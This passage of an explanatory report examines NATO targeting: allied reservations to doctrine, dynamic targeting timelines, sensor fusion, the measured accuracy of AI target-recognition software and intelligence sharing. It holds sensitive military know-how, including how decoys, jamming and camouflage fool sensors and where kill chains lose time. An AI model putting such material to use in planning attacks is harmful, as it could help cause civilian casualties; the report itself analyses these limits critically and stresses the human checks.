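How far commanders should delegate is a matter of judgment. NATO's 2025 manual recommends central planning, with authority for execution at the lowest appropriate level. Hart argues that NATO should delegate authority in advance. That would help with the many targets that are clearly military and far from civilians. It would help less with the depot, where the delay comes mainly from the village and from national governments, whose decisions NATO cannot delegate.

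### National reservations

A member state can accept a NATO manual and still record a reservation, a formal statement that it disagrees with part of the manual or will not apply that part. Belgium, Germany and the United States recorded reservations to the 2021 targeting manual. Several concern the law, such as the treatment of sites with both civilian and military uses, and others concern who does what in the targeting cycle. The printed record covers only reservations from the time of publication and may be incomplete.

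Germany and the United States object to the definition of a target for opposite reasons. The United States insists that a target must perform a function for the threat. Germany objects that the 2021 edition limits targets to an adversary, and it holds to the 2016 edition, which included every actor that the commander's plan addresses. A German planner who wants to send information to a neutral broadcaster could therefore call the broadcaster a target, but an American planner probably would not.

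The United States also wants NATO to build the prioritised target list its way. In the American system, a team in the air operations centre normally drafts the list, the joint commander approves it, and it returns to the centre for detailed planning. In NATO's system, the draft passes through working groups and a board at the joint headquarters. The joint commander makes the final decision in both systems, but whoever writes the first draft has considerable influence over what the commander sees. The American method probably saves a handover, since most air strike planning happens in the air operations centre, while NATO's method gives the land and maritime components an earlier voice. NATO's 2026 air manual still assigns the preparation of target lists to the board at the joint headquarters.

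In another reservation, the United States does not accept that a gender adviser must review a target before validation. This adviser analyses how an attack might affect women, men, girls and boys differently. The United States requires reviews by intelligence, operations and legal staff, and has no equivalent of the gender adviser at that stage.

The United States also does not support terms in the manual that lack agreed NATO status or have not gone through the proper procedure for new terms. "Target" and "time-sensitive target" are agreed terms, but NATO notes that the manual's definitions of "target engagement authority", "positive identification", "no-strike list" and "joint prioritised target list" apply only to that publication. Where the manual conflicts with NATO's more senior doctrine, American personnel have instructions to follow US doctrine.

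### What this means for shared software

Experienced officers can work around such differences by talking to each other, but a program needs explicit rules. If the NATO Joint Targeting System required a gender adviser's review before validating a target, files prepared under American rules would get stuck. If the review were optional, NATO staff could skip a step that their own manual requires. A workable system would have to record which country's rules the staff had applied and which checks they had completed.

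SACEUR may have approved an attack on the depot while the government that owns the aircraft is still considering it. A single "approved" status would hide that difference, so the program should show both decisions and who made them. It also needs one authoritative copy of the prioritised list, because an air operations centre and a joint headquarters could otherwise each revise their own.

Differences in definition also affect AI. A ranking program trained on American target files would have few examples of neutral broadcasters or civilian audiences, and might rank them badly or ignore them. Mixing American and NATO files could be worse if the training data did not include what the planners intended to do, because a high score for broadcasting to a village could then be mistaken for a high score for bombing it.

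NATO Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that develops the alliance's future methods and equipment, plans a system called Next Generation Targeting that could reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000. Spending one minute on each of the 1,000 would take a commander almost 17 hours. In practice the commander would have to delegate most of the decisions or approve targets in groups, and either choice would make the limits set in phase 1 more important. The command wants the system to support commanders without replacing them, and to let people trace how it reached a result. To trace the depot's place on the list, an officer would need to see the depot's score and also whose priorities and definitions the system had used.

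Buying the software is probably easier than getting the organisation, procedures and people right. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), published by the British defence research institute RUSI, observes that these have received far less attention than technology. It describes seamlessly connecting any sensor, decision-maker and weapon as still more a vision than a reality. The American reservations illustrate why, since a faster network would not settle which headquarters should draft the list.

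## Targets that move: dynamic targeting and the time available

NATO's air planning cycle lasts 72 hours, which is fast enough for an ammunition depot but far too slow for a lorry that parks, fires a missile and drives away. For such targets, the staff use dynamic targeting. They act within the current operating period, usually 24 hours, against targets they found or selected too late for deliberate planning.

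### On-call and unexpected targets

Deliberate targeting is planned action against validated targets that the staff already know exist. The plan may set a time for the attack, as with the depot on Thursday, or leave the target on call, which means the staff have planned what to do but not when. Suppose analysts know that an enemy brigade keeps six missile launchers in a forest. The staff can validate the launchers, choose a weapon and keep an aircraft ready before anyone knows where any of the launchers are. Once a sensor finds one, NATO normally attacks it through dynamic targeting, so an on-call target involves both methods.

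Most other dynamic targets are also ones the staff knew about in general but did not locate or select in time for the day's plan. A few are complete surprises, which the staff must develop, validate and rank on the spot. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), developing a target may take weeks or months in a joint headquarters but only minutes or hours in lower-level units. Lower-level units are faster partly because they do less, since they typically lack the people and equipment for the full joint procedure.

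If even dynamic targeting is too slow, NATO allows what it calls combat engagement. For example, a tank crew that meets an enemy tank on a road can fire without any targeting process, though the law and the rules of engagement still apply.

The line between deliberate and dynamic targeting is hard to draw. In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, Odom, a retired US general who advises army staffs during exercises, asks whether a target still counts as deliberate if the sensor finds it several kilometres from where the plan put it, and finds no clear answer in American doctrine. Odom has repeatedly seen divisions abandon their deliberate plans on the day and strike whatever their sensors found. The divisions did not record the results of the two methods separately, so they could not tell which worked better.

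### Time-sensitive and component-critical targets

"Deliberate" and "dynamic" describe how far ahead the staff planned. "Time-sensitive" and "component-critical" describe how urgent a commander considers the target, whichever method the staff use.

The joint commander decides which kinds of target are time-sensitive. A component-critical target is one that a component commander wants to attack immediately but that the joint commander has not ranked as time-sensitive. For example, the land commander might urgently want to stop a bridging unit that is an hour from a river, although the river hardly matters to the campaign as a whole. Component-critical targets may come just behind time-sensitive ones when components compete for drones and aircraft.

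NATO wants the joint commander to keep the list of time-sensitive categories short, because a long list of top priorities doesn't help anyone decide which aircraft to divert. The categories must also fall within the target sets that the North Atlantic Council has approved, so the quick procedure works only for kinds of target that the allied governments have already considered.

The commander's decisions go into a table called the time-sensitive target matrix. For each category of target, it lists the priority, the intended effect, who may approve an attack, how much collateral damage that person may accept and who must contribute to positive identification. In NATO's sample matrix, loaded missile launchers and dangerous anti-aircraft sites take priority over every planned target. Attacks on enemy leaders should happen as soon as possible, but without disrupting the most important planned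 attacks. SACEUR must approve an attack on a political leader, but a component commander can approve one on a military leader.

### Three tactical cycles

NATO lets its component commands choose among three ways of organising this work. Their steps overlap a great deal, but their emphasis differs.

| Cycle | Typical users | Where most of the effort goes |
|---|---|---|
| Find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess | Any component in dynamic targeting, often under an air operations centre | Keeping hold of one target until the attack |
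| Decide, detect, deliver, assess | Land forces, and other components with their own area and some independence | Settling beforehand what to look for and how to attack it |
| Find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, disseminate | Special operations forces | Using what one operation reveals to find the next target |

The first cycle is the kill chain described for the launcher in the valley. The US joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), adds an estimate of the target's "window of vulnerability", the period in which an attack is still possible. The staff make this estimate while they fix the target and update the estimate while they track the target. If the sensors lose the target, the staff usually have to fix it again and may have to find it again, which can use up the whole window. An aircraft that carries both a sensor and a weapon can save time by finding, fixing and attacking a target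 itself, with much less coordination.

*JP 3-60* notes that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing mostly require sensors, while targeting and engaging mostly require people, forces and decisions. Better sensors and image-recognition software therefore speed up only part of the chain.

The U.S. Army's standard targeting method is the decide-detect-deliver-assess cycle. The first step takes the longest. In it, staff list the targets whose loss would most help their own side and set standards for reports about them. A standard might require a location accurate to 100 metres and a sighting no more than ten minutes old. An artillery unit can then act on a report that meets the standard without debating whether the target is worth attacking. NATO still requires positive identification and a check of the legal and collateral damage limits before anyone fires.

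Special operations forces often look for a person hiding among civilians. The U.S. Army warns that finding such a person may take days or weeks, because analysts have to map the person's network and learn their routine. The raid then has to be quick. Much of its value may come from the documents and telephones that soldiers collect, which analysts use to identify other members of the network. NATO considers this cycle of search, raid and analysis especially useful when forces seek permission to attack only after they have detected the target.

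A joint headquarters has to translate between these vocabularies. A land officer's "detect" covers most of what an air officer calls find, fix and track. American doctrine is inconsistent about where the special forces' cycle fits. *JP 3-60* calls it a subset of the kill chain, while the U.S. Army places it inside its own four steps. The four older US services share a manual for dynamic targeting, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), but its distribution is restricted.

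### A launcher that stays for 20 minutes

A simple calculation shows why minutes matter. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any real force.

Suppose a launcher stays at a site for 20 minutes on average, and is equally likely to leave in the next minute however long it has already been there. Its length of stay then follows an exponential distribution. The chance that it is still there after t minutes is exp(−t/20), which is 78% after 5 minutes, 37% after 20 minutes and 5% after 60 minutes.

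Suppose also that the chain from sensor to weapon takes 60 minutes. Detection takes 5 minutes, identification 15, the estimate of civilian harm and the legal review together 20, the commander's approval 10, and assigning a weapon and flying it to the site 10. The weapon would then arrive at an empty site 19 times out of 20.

| Version of the chain | Identification | Review and approval | Detection, weapon assignment and flight | Total | Chance that the launcher is still there |
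|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 min | 30 min | 15 min | 60 min | 5% |
| Faster identification | 1 min | 30 min | 15 min | 46 min | 10% |
| Faster review and approval | 15 min | 5 min | 15 min | 35 min | 17% |
| Both | 1 min | 5 min | 15 min | 21 min | 35% |

Software that identifies the launcher in one minute instead of 15 raises the chance only from 5% to 10%. Most of the remaining time goes to human checks, and cutting review and approval from 30 minutes to 5 as well raises the chance to 35%. Each minute saved, at any step, raises the chance by about a twentieth of its current value.

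The result depends heavily on the assumption about how launchers behave. A trained crew may follow a fixed drill. If every launcher left exactly 20 minutes after a sensor first detected it, even the 21-minute chain would miss every time, and saving one more minute would matter more than saving the previous 39. But if a drone could follow the launcher to its next hiding place, the attackers might have hours.

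Arriving in time helps only if the lorry really is a launcher. A timber lorry that also stops for 20 minutes on average is just as likely to still be there when the weapon arrives. Shortening the chain from 60 to 21 minutes therefore also makes a mistaken strike on that lorry seven times as likely, unless somebody notices the error in the five minutes left for checking.

### How faster detection puts pressure on the checks

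Review and approval take half of the time in the original chain, and almost two thirds once software has cut identification to one minute, although the checks themselves are no slower. A commander who has just lost another launcher will probably notice that they are now the obvious place to save time.

The staff can gain some time without shortening any check. *JP 3-60* allows them to start work on the "target" step while earlier steps are still under way. Suppose that as soon as a sensor detects the launcher, one team identifies it, another estimates the harm and an aircraft sets off. The longest of these tasks, the harm estimate, takes 20 minutes. With 5 minutes for detection beforehand and 10 for approval afterwards, the whole chain takes 35 minutes instead of 60, and the chance rises to 17%. Faster identification would then save no time, because approval would still have to wait for the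 harm estimate.

Having too many targets can also delay review. A review team that needs 20 minutes for each target can handle three an hour. If new software raises the number of candidates from two an hour to ten, seven are left over after the first hour, and a launcher added to the end of that queue will wait more than two hours for a review. By then it will almost certainly have gone. The team could take the newest candidates first, but it would still complete only three reviews an hour, and some of those would be of false alarms.

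Odom describes the same limit in American divisions. Dynamic targeting needs a team of analysts who can combine satellite images, intercepted signals and video at once, and most divisions can staff only one such team around the clock without outside help. The officer who turns this intelligence into artillery targets can also process only a limited number an hour. Odom suggests creating two to four teams, adding targeting officers and seating them with the people who run current operations and airspace. These are one experienced observer's impressions from exercises, unsupported by figures, but they fit NATO's experience in Libya, where a shortage of targeting specialists also delayed the work.

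More staff would cost money and take years to train, so a commander in the middle of a battle can more easily tell the existing team to spend five minutes on each target instead of 20. This is probably the greatest danger of faster detection, because each such order may seem reasonable and nobody can immediately see which errors the longer review would have caught. Research on automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies, is another reason to worry about hurried reviewers.

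The checks are not always the slowest step. Better sensors would have helped the crews that hunted Scuds in 1991 more than faster legal review. In a desert with no civilians for miles, the estimate of civilian harm might take two minutes and the flight 15. A force needs to time each step of its own targeting chain before it decides which to shorten.

Odom expects AI to make dynamic targeting much easier, but also expects a war against Russia or China to push divisions back towards deliberate planning, because the divisions would have many targets and few munitions. Deliberate planning lets them match the best weapon to each target. The U.S. Army's *Fighting the Enemy, Not the Plan* describes a middle course from an American exercise, in which a corps used regular meetings to update its targets within the 24-hour air tasking cycle, so that it could adjust the plan without abandoning it.

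### Authority delegated in advance

Most of the 10 minutes for approval in the example might go to finding the commander, explaining the situation and waiting for an answer. Delegating target engagement authority in advance saves most of that time. NATO recommends delegating it to the lowest practical level for time-sensitive targets. According to *JP 3-60*, the key to success is to coordinate and decide as much as possible beforehand. *JP 3-60* would give the authority to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crew.

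The joint commander then approves a category of attacks without seeing the individual cases. NATO's sample matrix allows a component commander to attack a threatening anti-aircraft site "with any available asset". The joint commander may have pictured a site in open country when signing that line, but the real one may stand beside a block of flats, and only the people on duty can notice the difference. Delegation also removes a check by someone less involved in the fight. Such a check might have helped at Kunduz in 2009, where the colonel feared an attack on his own base.

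Doctrine explicitly allows commanders to accept more risk in exchange for speed. NATO's joint commander may decide that a target is so dangerous that forces should attack it as soon as they detect it, as long as they obey the law. *JP 3-60* gives the example of an enemy's weapons of mass destruction. In a major war, the commander may accept more danger to civilians and friendly troops to respond faster, but in a smaller operation might insist on slower, more detailed coordination. One danger to friendly troops is that their own side will hit them by mistake. Diverting aircraft also leaves some other task undone.

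A commander can limit these risks by attaching conditions to the authority. It might apply only outside towns, only when two different sensors agree, or only when the staff expect no civilian casualties. Any other case would go up the chain of command and take longer. The representative of the government that owns the aircraft needs similar authority from the capital, or calling there for approval will use up the minutes saved.

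Preparation can save time with less harm to the checks. Intelligence staff can often predict where launchers are likely to appear and map nearby farms, schools and clinics beforehand, and the air component can keep an aircraft close by. Suppose this cuts the review from 20 minutes to 10, delegation cuts approval to 2, and the waiting aircraft needs only 3 minutes to receive its orders and arrive. With five minutes for detection and one for identification, the chain again takes 21 minutes and the chance is again 35%, but the staff now have 12 minutes for review and approval instead of 5. However, the aircraft has to circle for hours and may never find anything to attack, and somebody has to check what has changed since the preparation.

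### Where speed seldom matters

Speed is often decisive against missile launchers, artillery that moves after firing, air defence radars that switch on only briefly, and people who are passing through, but seldom against bridges, factories or depots. Even a headquarters that moves every two days on average would be there 98% of the time after a 60-minute chain. Cutting the chain to 21 minutes would raise that only to 99%, and would remove 25 minutes of review and approval.

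The kind of object is only a rough guide to urgency, because a fixed target can become urgent too. An airfield matters more while bombers are preparing to take off, and a depot matters less once its shells have been moved. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* distinguishes targets that need an immediate response from targets that have to be hit at a particular time, and mentions a bridge when discussing this distinction. A ground commander might want a bridge destroyed just before an enemy column reaches it, but not so early that the enemy can find another route. The staff can prepare that attack days ahead, so only the final order has to be quick.

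Staff can also mistake a stationary target for an urgent one, especially when it appears suddenly on a screen. Under *JP 3-60*, they pass a newly detected target to deliberate planning if it does not need dynamic targeting. They can then ask for another photograph, consult a second source or wait until the workers have gone home. NATO requires commanders to take every feasible precaution against unintended harm, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. A staff with two days to study a depot therefore has less excuse for overlooking a clinic than a staff with 20 minutes to stop a missile.

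AI may still be valuable for fixed targets, but mainly by increasing the number that analysts can prepare each day. If software helps them prepare 300 targets a day, such as depots and bridges, instead of 30, and each still needs a 20-minute review, the reviews will take 100 working hours a day instead of 10. Most of these targets will still be there the next day, so the extra work calls for more reviewers or a shorter target list.

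## Detecting and identifying targets by combining sensors

Before a commander can consider attacking the launcher in the valley, somebody has to turn light, radar echoes and radio signals into a statement such as "missile launcher, at these coordinates, give or take ten metres". Much of this work is sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what and where an object is. Software now does a large part of it. How reliable the result is depends on how rare the target is and how closely the scene resembles the software's training images.

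### What the sensors record

A drone's video camera takes about 30 pictures a second, so an analyst can watch a lorry stop and its crew get out. But the camera covers a small area, and cloud blocks its view. At night the drone needs an infrared camera, which records heat. A satellite can photograph a whole valley at once, but then it moves on, and the next picture may come hours later.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. An aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into an image. The image does not look much like a photograph. Metal corners appear as bright points, and the same lorry can look quite different from another angle. Other radars measure a vehicle's speed but record little of its shape.

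Signals interception works only if the target transmits. A radio signal may reveal what kind of unit is using it, but often gives only a rough position. If a receiver 20 kilometres away measures the direction to within two degrees, the transmitter could be up to 700 metres to either side of the measured line. The farm is 300 metres from the launcher, so this signal alone could not show which of the two it came from.

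These sensors produce far more data than people can examine. In 2022 an executive of the American satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

### From a picture to a labelled box

Developers usually train image-recognition software by giving a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, pictures in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled it. Training changes the numbers a little at a time until the network's boxes and labels mostly match the human ones. Given a new picture, the network produces boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user sets a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and the screen shows only the boxes that score above it.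 Lowering the threshold finds more vehicles but also causes more false alarms.

Engineers describe this trade-off with two measures. Precision is the share of the boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that the network finds. In *Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity*, Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen (2026) trained a detector on 420 photographs of military vehicles and tested it on 320 others. The detector found 688 of 1,079 vehicles and raised 49 false alarms, so its precision was 93% and its recall 64%. When they added 420 computer-generated images to the training, false alarms fell to 15, but the detector found only 521 vehicles. For a first search, the version trained only on photographs is probably better, because a missed launcher is harder to notice than a wrong box.

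The 93% would probably be lower in a real search. The test pictures contained more than three vehicles each on average, whereas most pictures of a large area contain none. If the detector raised false alarms at the same rate on empty pictures, 10,000 of them would yield about 1,500. (The true rate may be lower, since a false alarm in such tests can also be a real vehicle with the wrong label.)

Detecting a vehicle is easier than identifying it. The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) distinguishes detection, which locates a possible target in a large image, from classification, which assigns it to a category. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite images for the US government. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) notes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while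 targeting may require telling a T-72 from the newer T-90. Even the exact type may not show whose tank it is, since Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s.

### Following one object

When the satellite, the drone and the radio receiver each report something in the valley, the software has to work out which reports describe the same object. It first converts the reports to the same clock and coordinates. A lorry travelling at 10 metres a second covers 100 metres in ten seconds, so a ten-second error in one sensor's clock can make one lorry look like two.

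Most tracking programs then repeat two steps, predict and update. The best-known method is the Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman. For a lorry on a straight road, the two steps are:

predicted position = last position + speed × time elapsed

new position = predicted position + K × (measured position − predicted position)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves towards the new measurement. It equals P / (P + R), where P is the square of the typical error in the prediction and R is the square of the typical error in the measurement. More accurate measurements therefore get more weight.

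Say the lorry was at the 0-metre mark five seconds ago, moving at 10 metres a second. The program predicts it is now at 50 metres, with a typical error of 20 metres. The drone measures 62 metres, with a typical error of 10 metres. K is 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8, so the new estimate is 50 + 0.8 × 12 = 59.6 metres. Its typical error is about 9 metres, slightly less than the drone's.

The program accepts a measurement for this track only if it is close enough to the predicted position. A common limit is three times the combined typical error, here about 67 metres. If a timber lorry overtakes the launcher, both may be within that distance. If the program chooses the wrong one, the marker and its "launcher" label move to the lorry. The aircraft would then attack the wrong vehicle, even if every measurement was accurate.

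While the launcher is under trees, the program has no measurements and can only predict its position. If the speed estimate is accurate to within 3 metres a second, the predicted position can be 180 metres out after a minute. Several lorries may then drive out of the wood, and somebody has to identify the launcher again.

Tracking also lets the software classify the object many times and combine the labels from hundreds of video frames. But these labels are not independent, because a net that hides the missile in the first frame probably hides it in the last one too.

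Finally, the crew needs coordinates with a stated error, because the location of an object detected on a screen may not be precise enough to aim at. A camera that points one degree off misplaces an object five kilometres away by 87 metres. Averaging many measurements reduces random errors, but not the error from a crooked camera mount, which shifts every measurement the same way. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's public description of its work, still lists automating the location accuracy of detections among its objectives.

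### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, 50 of which are launchers. A detector that finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles will flag 45 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so only 31% of its alarms will be right.

Suppose a second sensor of equal quality examines every flagged vehicle. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it confirms about 40 of the 45 launchers and one of the other vehicles, so 98% of the confirmed vehicles are launchers. If both sensors mistake half of the other flagged vehicles for launchers, perhaps because those vehicles are good decoys, about 50 false alarms remain and only 45% of the confirmed vehicles are launchers.

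| Rule for raising an alarm | Launchers found, of 50 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Both sensors agree, independent errors | 40 | 1 | 98% |
| Both sensors agree, half of the false alarms fool both | 40 | 50 | 45% |
| Either sensor is enough, independent errors | 49 | 198 | 20% |

Requiring both sensors to agree raises the number of missed launchers from five to about ten. A force that fears a missile attack might prefer to act on a detection from either sensor and accept the extra work for its analysts. That would be a reasonable way to decide where to send a drone but a very bad way to decide where to drop a bomb.

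Before any alarm, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. A launcher is 90 times as likely as another vehicle to set off the detector, so one alarm raises the odds to 90 to 199. A second, independent alarm multiplies them by 90 again, to about 41 to 1. When half of the false alarms occur on both sensors, the second alarm multiplies the odds by less than 2. Fusion software that assumes the alarms are independent would report 98% confidence in both cases.

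Combining sensors helps most when they make mistakes for different reasons. Two cameras pointed at the same tarpaulin will often make the same mistake, and so may two networks trained on the same images. A second analyst who has seen the first analyst's label is not fully independent either. A camera and a radio receiver are less likely to make the same mistake.

The result also depends on the number of launchers. If the region held only five, about 4% of the same single detector's alerts would be correct. Using other intelligence to narrow the search can help almost as much as adding a second sensor. In a forest with 500 vehicles, 40 of them launchers, 89% of the detector's alerts would be correct.

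### What recent tests measured

The best-known figures for Maven, the American military's image-recognition programme, became public in 2024. In tests, its software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Developers had trained it largely on desert scenes, and it did worse elsewhere. These figures are now outdated and don't apply to the current American models or to whatever models an ally connects to NATO's system.

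Newer official figures are hard to find. NGA took over Maven's imagery work in 2023. It says Maven has helped with several goals, including improving its models "to meet or exceed human" performance, but it gives no numbers and does not make clear whether the models have reached that level. In 2024 the agency announced a pilot programme to accredit such models by a common standard (DefenseScoop, 2024). It has since accredited two, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Accreditation should make models easier to compare, but outsiders still cannot tell how often either accredited model makes errors such as mistaking a lorry for a launcher.

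*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available detectors on 80 military videos from France and Norway. The work was part of STORE, a European Defence Fund project, and the team included researchers from the military equipment makers Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not name their type. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds. Every detector scored below 10 on small objects seen from the air, under a stricter version of the measure.

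These scores are not as bad as they look. None of the detectors had been trained on military pictures, and some lost points because the box they drew around a tank left out its gun barrel, which hardly matters to an analyst who wants to know that a tank is there. Retraining on drone pictures of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial video from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on video from the ground. The team did not test large models that handle both images and text, which might do better. The results suggest that an army cannot simply download a detector and use it, but they do not measure how well a purpose-built one works.

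A radar test gives more reason for concern, because its networks had trained on the same types of vehicle they had to recognise. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) began with MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years. The network identified 99% of the vehicles correctly. When Shaya trained and tested it on images with the vehicle blanked out, it still identified 73% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Much of the usual score can therefore come from the ground around the vehicle.

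Shaya next used a larger set with 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network was right 96.8% of the time in familiar scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in new, more cluttered ones. Hiding the background raised this to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of its errors. A second network, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, was right 16.8% of the time in the new scenes. Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. It averaged 57% when the training images came from a radar angle 15 degrees away from the test angle, and 26% at 45 degrees.

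A military system would probably not score exactly 22.8%, because telling 40 cars, buses and lorries apart is harder than separating launchers from everything else, and secret systems have far more training data. But their scores are also likely to fall in unfamiliar scenes, and a buyer who tests a system only in familiar scenes would not notice the drop. NATO could ask for scores from a place, season and viewing angle that the developers did not use.

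Pierson is more optimistic about the technology, calling it mature for detecting changes and following objects, and blames institutions for its slow adoption. Pierson may well be right about those two tasks, since an alert that something in a valley has changed can be useful without a correct label. But the tests by Shaya and by Liezenga and colleagues suggest that precise identification in unfamiliar places is still a technical problem as well as an institutional one.

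### Snow, camouflage and other surprises

Bad weather seems mainly to make detection software miss targets. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested small-drone detectors in simulated weather. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of alarms that were false hardly changed. If the same holds for launchers, a lack of detections during a snowstorm is weak evidence that no launchers are present.

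In a desert, the sand can be about as warm as a parked lorry, so the lorry almost disappears from an infrared picture. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that collections of infrared drone images differ substantially in place, time of day, weather and sensor, which makes it hard to build one detector that works on all of them. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, found that such differences also make detectors for ordinary aerial photographs perform worse. Adapting a detector to a new region recovered some of the loss, improving its scores by 4 to 23%.

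Camouflage can also make it harder for a detector to tell vehicle types apart. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 close-up photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. Its score fell from 86.6 out of 100 on uncovered vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The camouflaged vehicles were mostly still easy to see, but branches and nets hid the details that distinguish one type from another. Using image-editing AI to add camouflage to the training pictures raised the score to 69.9, while drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised it to 62.6.

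Artificial camouflage did not help with multi-spectral covers, a specialised military camouflage, probably because the editing software had been trained on few pictures of them. After the team adjusted the software with 14 pairs of pictures, the detector's score on these covers rose from 75.4 to as much as 79.8, though its results on other camouflage got somewhat worse. A few good photographs may therefore help a lot, provided that somebody has them and is allowed to share them.

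A classifier normally chooses from a fixed list of labels, so it may label an unfamiliar launcher a crane lorry and give that label a high score. Shaya found a related effect when most types of vehicle had training images from the test angle and a few did not. With a 45-degree gap between training and test angles, the network identified those few correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from the test angle. It mostly confused them with the better-documented types. Adding training images of some enemy vehicles can therefore make recognition of others worse.

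An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. A cheap decoy may imitate only a launcher's visible appearance. A better one adds a heater and metal reflectors so that it also resembles a launcher to infrared sensors and radar. It then produces the same kind of shared errors that undermined the second check in the example. Jamming can hide a radar's echoes in noise or add false ones. Interference with satellite navigation can shift a drone's estimate of its own position, and therefore the position of everything it reports. Comparing sensors may reveal such deception, but only if the software displays the disagreement instead of averaging the conflicting readings.

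Training data also goes out of date as the enemy modifies its vehicles and camouflage. Pierson criticises approval procedures that freeze a model at the moment of purchase. Frequent updates would help, but each one can introduce new errors, so at least some retesting is needed.

### What a confidence score leaves out

A confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the label is right only if the model is well calibrated, that is, if about 90% of the boxes with that score turn out to be correct. Developers can check this on test pictures, but the result does not carry over to a new place, season or proportion of launchers. The detector in the example could become much less reliable simply because most of the launchers had left the region.

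Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score helps settle only one of the questions that matter for a lawful strike. Suppose the software labels an object a launcher with a score of 99%, and the label is correct. The launcher may be a wreck, or the enemy may have abandoned it and children may be climbing on it. A school bus may have just stopped nearby. The score could still be 99% in each case, because it measures only how likely the label is to be correct.

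Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, a summary of an investigation by journalists and researchers, describes such a gap. During the American raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software detected a vehicle, and a ground commander then called in an attack. According to the investigation, the vehicle carried a farm worker and two friends. The friends died and the worker lost an arm. The US military rejected the worker's claim. As far as this account goes, the software was correct that there was a vehicle, but the attackers also needed to know who was in it.

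Errors can also build up as people draw conclusions from labels. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes a fictional attack in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. Software recognises large boxes or crates beside some lorries, and an analyst concludes that they are connected with recent attacks. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the objects are crates, a 90% chance that such crates hold weapons, and a 90% chance that the people loading them are fighters. The chance that all three are true is 73%, but a report may state them as a single fact.

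The law sets no numerical threshold for resolving doubt about a target. NATO's targeting manual instructs staff who doubt whether a normally civilian object is helping the enemy to presume that it is not. The United States rejects this in a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that the presumption could require more certainty than combat allows. An American officer and a German officer who see the same confidence score of 0.7 could therefore have different instructions for handling their doubt. Pierson finds little American doctrine on how to handle confidence scores.

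### Sharing data across the alliance

Much of the work of combining sensor data is clerical. CSIS describes sensors with custom data formats that do not easily work together, and analysts who used to carry printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, recalled that analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. By 2024 the American command for the Middle East was feeding 179 data sources into the Maven Smart System, the software that displays the results.

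NATO has a standard for exchanging military intelligence data, which its targeting manual lists as AIntP-03. A common format lets one country's computer open another's file, but the countries also have to record the same details and define their terms the same way. Each sensor report needs to include the time of the observation, the coordinate system, the likely error and the kind of sensor. If one country's "launcher" includes the lorries that carry spare missiles and another's does not, the software may combine the two labels without warning.

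Secrecy is harder to deal with than formats. A government may release the launcher's position but withhold the picture, because the picture would reveal how good its satellite is. The receiving staff then cannot check the label or judge the error. They also may not know how the other country checked it. NATO removed vetting, a check on the intelligence behind a target, from its 2021 manual because vetting is a national responsibility.

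Withholding the source can also lead staff to count the same evidence twice. Suppose two allies each report the launcher, and both reports come from the same satellite picture. A fusion program that treats them as independent would raise its confidence from 31% to 98%, although the second report added no new evidence. Each report could carry a code number for the original picture, which would show that the reports share a source without revealing the picture itself. But governments would have to agree on the codes and keep them when they rewrite a report, and some may not want to disclose even that much.

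Getting permission to share also takes time. CSIS calls the American procedure for releasing intelligence to foreign partners notoriously slow, and describes a Maven function that helps staff process requests. In the earlier launcher example, an hour's wait for permission would take as long as the whole original chain. Governments can avoid much of that wait by agreeing in advance to release certain kinds of report, such as the type, time and position of a launcher, without the image.

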